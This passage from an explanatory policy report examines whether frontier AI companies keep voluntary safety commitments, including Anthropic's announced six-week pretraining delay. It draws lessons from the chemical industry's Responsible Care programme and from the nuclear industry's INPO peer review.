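A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments did not require publication and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The researchers also looked only at each company's own documents, which favored companies that described their work well. The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company may have been doing the same work before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to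 show whether it changed what they do.

OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments through their 2024 agreements with CAISI, a government laboratory. The other fourteen companies may have talked to officials too, but they had no comparable agreements to cite. The agreements gave the two companies a specific way to keep a vague promise and allowed outsiders to see that they had kept it.

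### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. No published rule appears to have required the delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart.

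Anthropic also diverted staff to safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company may extend the delay if it has not made enough progress by January.

The delay probably postpones dangerous abilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a median postponement of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic can still improve its methods through other research while it waits to start the training run.

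Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. The same forecasters expect this to have a larger effect. They estimate that if the company kept up the practice as AI took over more research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to impose at first, would postpone them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the effect of a pause depends more on which work stops than on how long it stops.

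The delay shows that competitive pressure does not always win. It is weaker evidence that companies keep promises, since Anthropic chose the delay itself and could also choose to end it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns. He called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions by each company.

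Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would now spend its computing power on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Staff would know, and one reader thought somebody would speak out if the pause were fake. Outside evaluators embedded in the company could also check, if they had access to the training schedule and each project's computing use.

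### What has held Anthropic to its course

Amodei thinks companies can also gain from good behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices had persuaded them to join. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. He believes customers and journalists can have a similar influence.

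This is one executive's account of his own strategy, so it should be read with some caution. It fits the early history of safety policies, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months of Anthropic's, but it fits less well now that several leading companies have loosened their promises to pause. Recruits may reward a company for publishing a policy without noticing when it later weakens a clause deep in the document.

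Employees can hold a company to its word more directly, because they see what outsiders cannot. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously and requires that the board be updated on those reports every quarter. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. In the invented example, such rules would raise the chance of being caught, even without a government test.

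Critics were pressuring Anthropic before the delay. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public in November, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke there. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is poor evidence of what investors would accept if a competitor took the lead.

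Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough. He wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's policy promised something close to this until February, but the law would also bind its competitors.

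### What the chemical industry's promises achieved

Other industries have tried voluntary safety programmes for much longer. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and contact with neighbouring communities. Members had to adopt the codes, but in the early years they mostly assessed their own performance, and the association did not expel companies that did badly.

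In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used emissions data for 1987 to 1996 that about 3,600 American factories were required to report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that such a programme is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can gain the reputation that comes with membership without making the improvements it calls for.

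A comparison like this has to account for members having chosen to join, which Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to do in a 2013 study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with similar plants outside the programme. This was a large difference, because pollution across all the plants was falling by only about 4% a year.

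In a separate 2013 study, the same two researchers found almost the opposite for accidents. They estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 69%, or roughly three a year for every 100 plants. A likely explanation is that companies had their own reasons to follow good advice about accidents, since an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its own staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

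If that explanation is right, AI companies should keep their commitments most reliably where they would suffer the damage themselves. For example, they have a strong commercial reason to prevent the theft of a model's weights, although their public evidence on this was poor in 2024. They have less reason to pay for safeguards against someone using their model to help start an epidemic, because most of the victims would be strangers and investigators might never trace the cause.

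Public data made these studies possible. The government required every large plant to report its emissions in the same way, whether or not it had joined the programme, so researchers could compare what members did with what they promised. No equivalent data exist for AI, but researchers could make the same comparison for frontier safety policies if governments regularly tested named models, or required companies to report figures on incidents and unfixed weaknesses.

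### Why nuclear operators accept peer review

The American nuclear industry had better results with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which plant operators founded in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other operators. The team watches people at work, compares what they do with the best practice in the industry, and grades the plant from 1 to 5.

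INPO keeps the reports confidential, which makes it easier for workers to talk about mistakes. But chief executives learn one another's grades, and a poor grade embarrasses them in front of the people whose opinion they care about most. The title of Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' shared belief that an accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry.

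Two outside bodies give plant operators reason to care about their INPO grades. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad review costs an operator money even if the public never hears of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can order a plant to close.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator added to peer review. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and senior executives left. The plant stayed closed for about two years. The company made deep changes only once it could no longer sell electricity from the plant.

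American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to the federal Energy Information Administration. These figures measure reliability and only indirectly safety, though a plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly is usually well run. INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement, because the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island and the industry gained experience.

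Even under this system, INPO's reviewers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. By the time workers found it in 2002, acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold back the pressure. The commission later fined the operator $5.45 million.

### What carries over to AI

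| | Responsible Care in its early years | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the companies themselves | Teams that include staff from other operators | The companies, testers they invite and, at six US companies, auditors due by the end of the month |
| Who can act on a bad result | A trade association that did not expel members for it | An insurer and a regulator that can close a plant | Mostly the company itself, with some powers for regulators in the EU and a few US states |
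| Do members compete for customers? | Yes | Hardly at all in the 1980s | Yes, intensely |

INPO's practice of confidential review transfers well from nuclear power to AI. AISI already reports weaknesses to companies privately, and the companies have fixed many of them. INPO's history suggests that confidential review can work without publication if a bad result automatically reaches someone who can penalize the company. AISI's reports now go mainly to the company and to other officials, most of whom have no power to act on them.

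Insurers might impose some of that cost. They could charge an AI company more if independent experts broke its safeguards within hours, or refuse to cover a model that nobody outside the company had tested. American law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, but no similar rule covers frontier AI. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, since they have few past losses to learn from and the worst outcomes could cost more than any insurer could pay.

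The shared fear of an accident applies only partly to AI companies. A disaster caused by one AI model could bring strict rules for every company, so they all have some interest in one another's safety. But electricity companies in the 1980s mostly served their own regions and could often recover safety costs from their customers through regulated prices, while an AI company that stops to fix a problem may lose customers to a competitor within weeks. It would also be reluctant to let that competitor's engineers inspect its work, because they might learn how its next model works. Government testers or independent experts are better placed to carry out inspections.

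INPO's methods would be hard to copy too. Its inspectors knew what a well-run control room looked like, and visiting every two years was reasonable because reactors change slowly. Experts still disagree about which AI safeguards are adequate, and a review of one model may be out of date when the next one appears. A grade for an AI company would have to cover both the state of its latest model and how the company makes decisions, such as whether it finishes testing before a release and fixes the problems testers find.

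The regulator's role is in principle the easiest part to transfer to AI, and most AI testing bodies lack it. An AI regulator would not need to examine every model or write every standard. At Peach Bottom, the regulator mattered because it could act on its own evidence after the company had ignored years of good advice. An AI regulator with that power would also change the choice in the invented example, because the company could not escape a shutdown order by rewriting its own policy.
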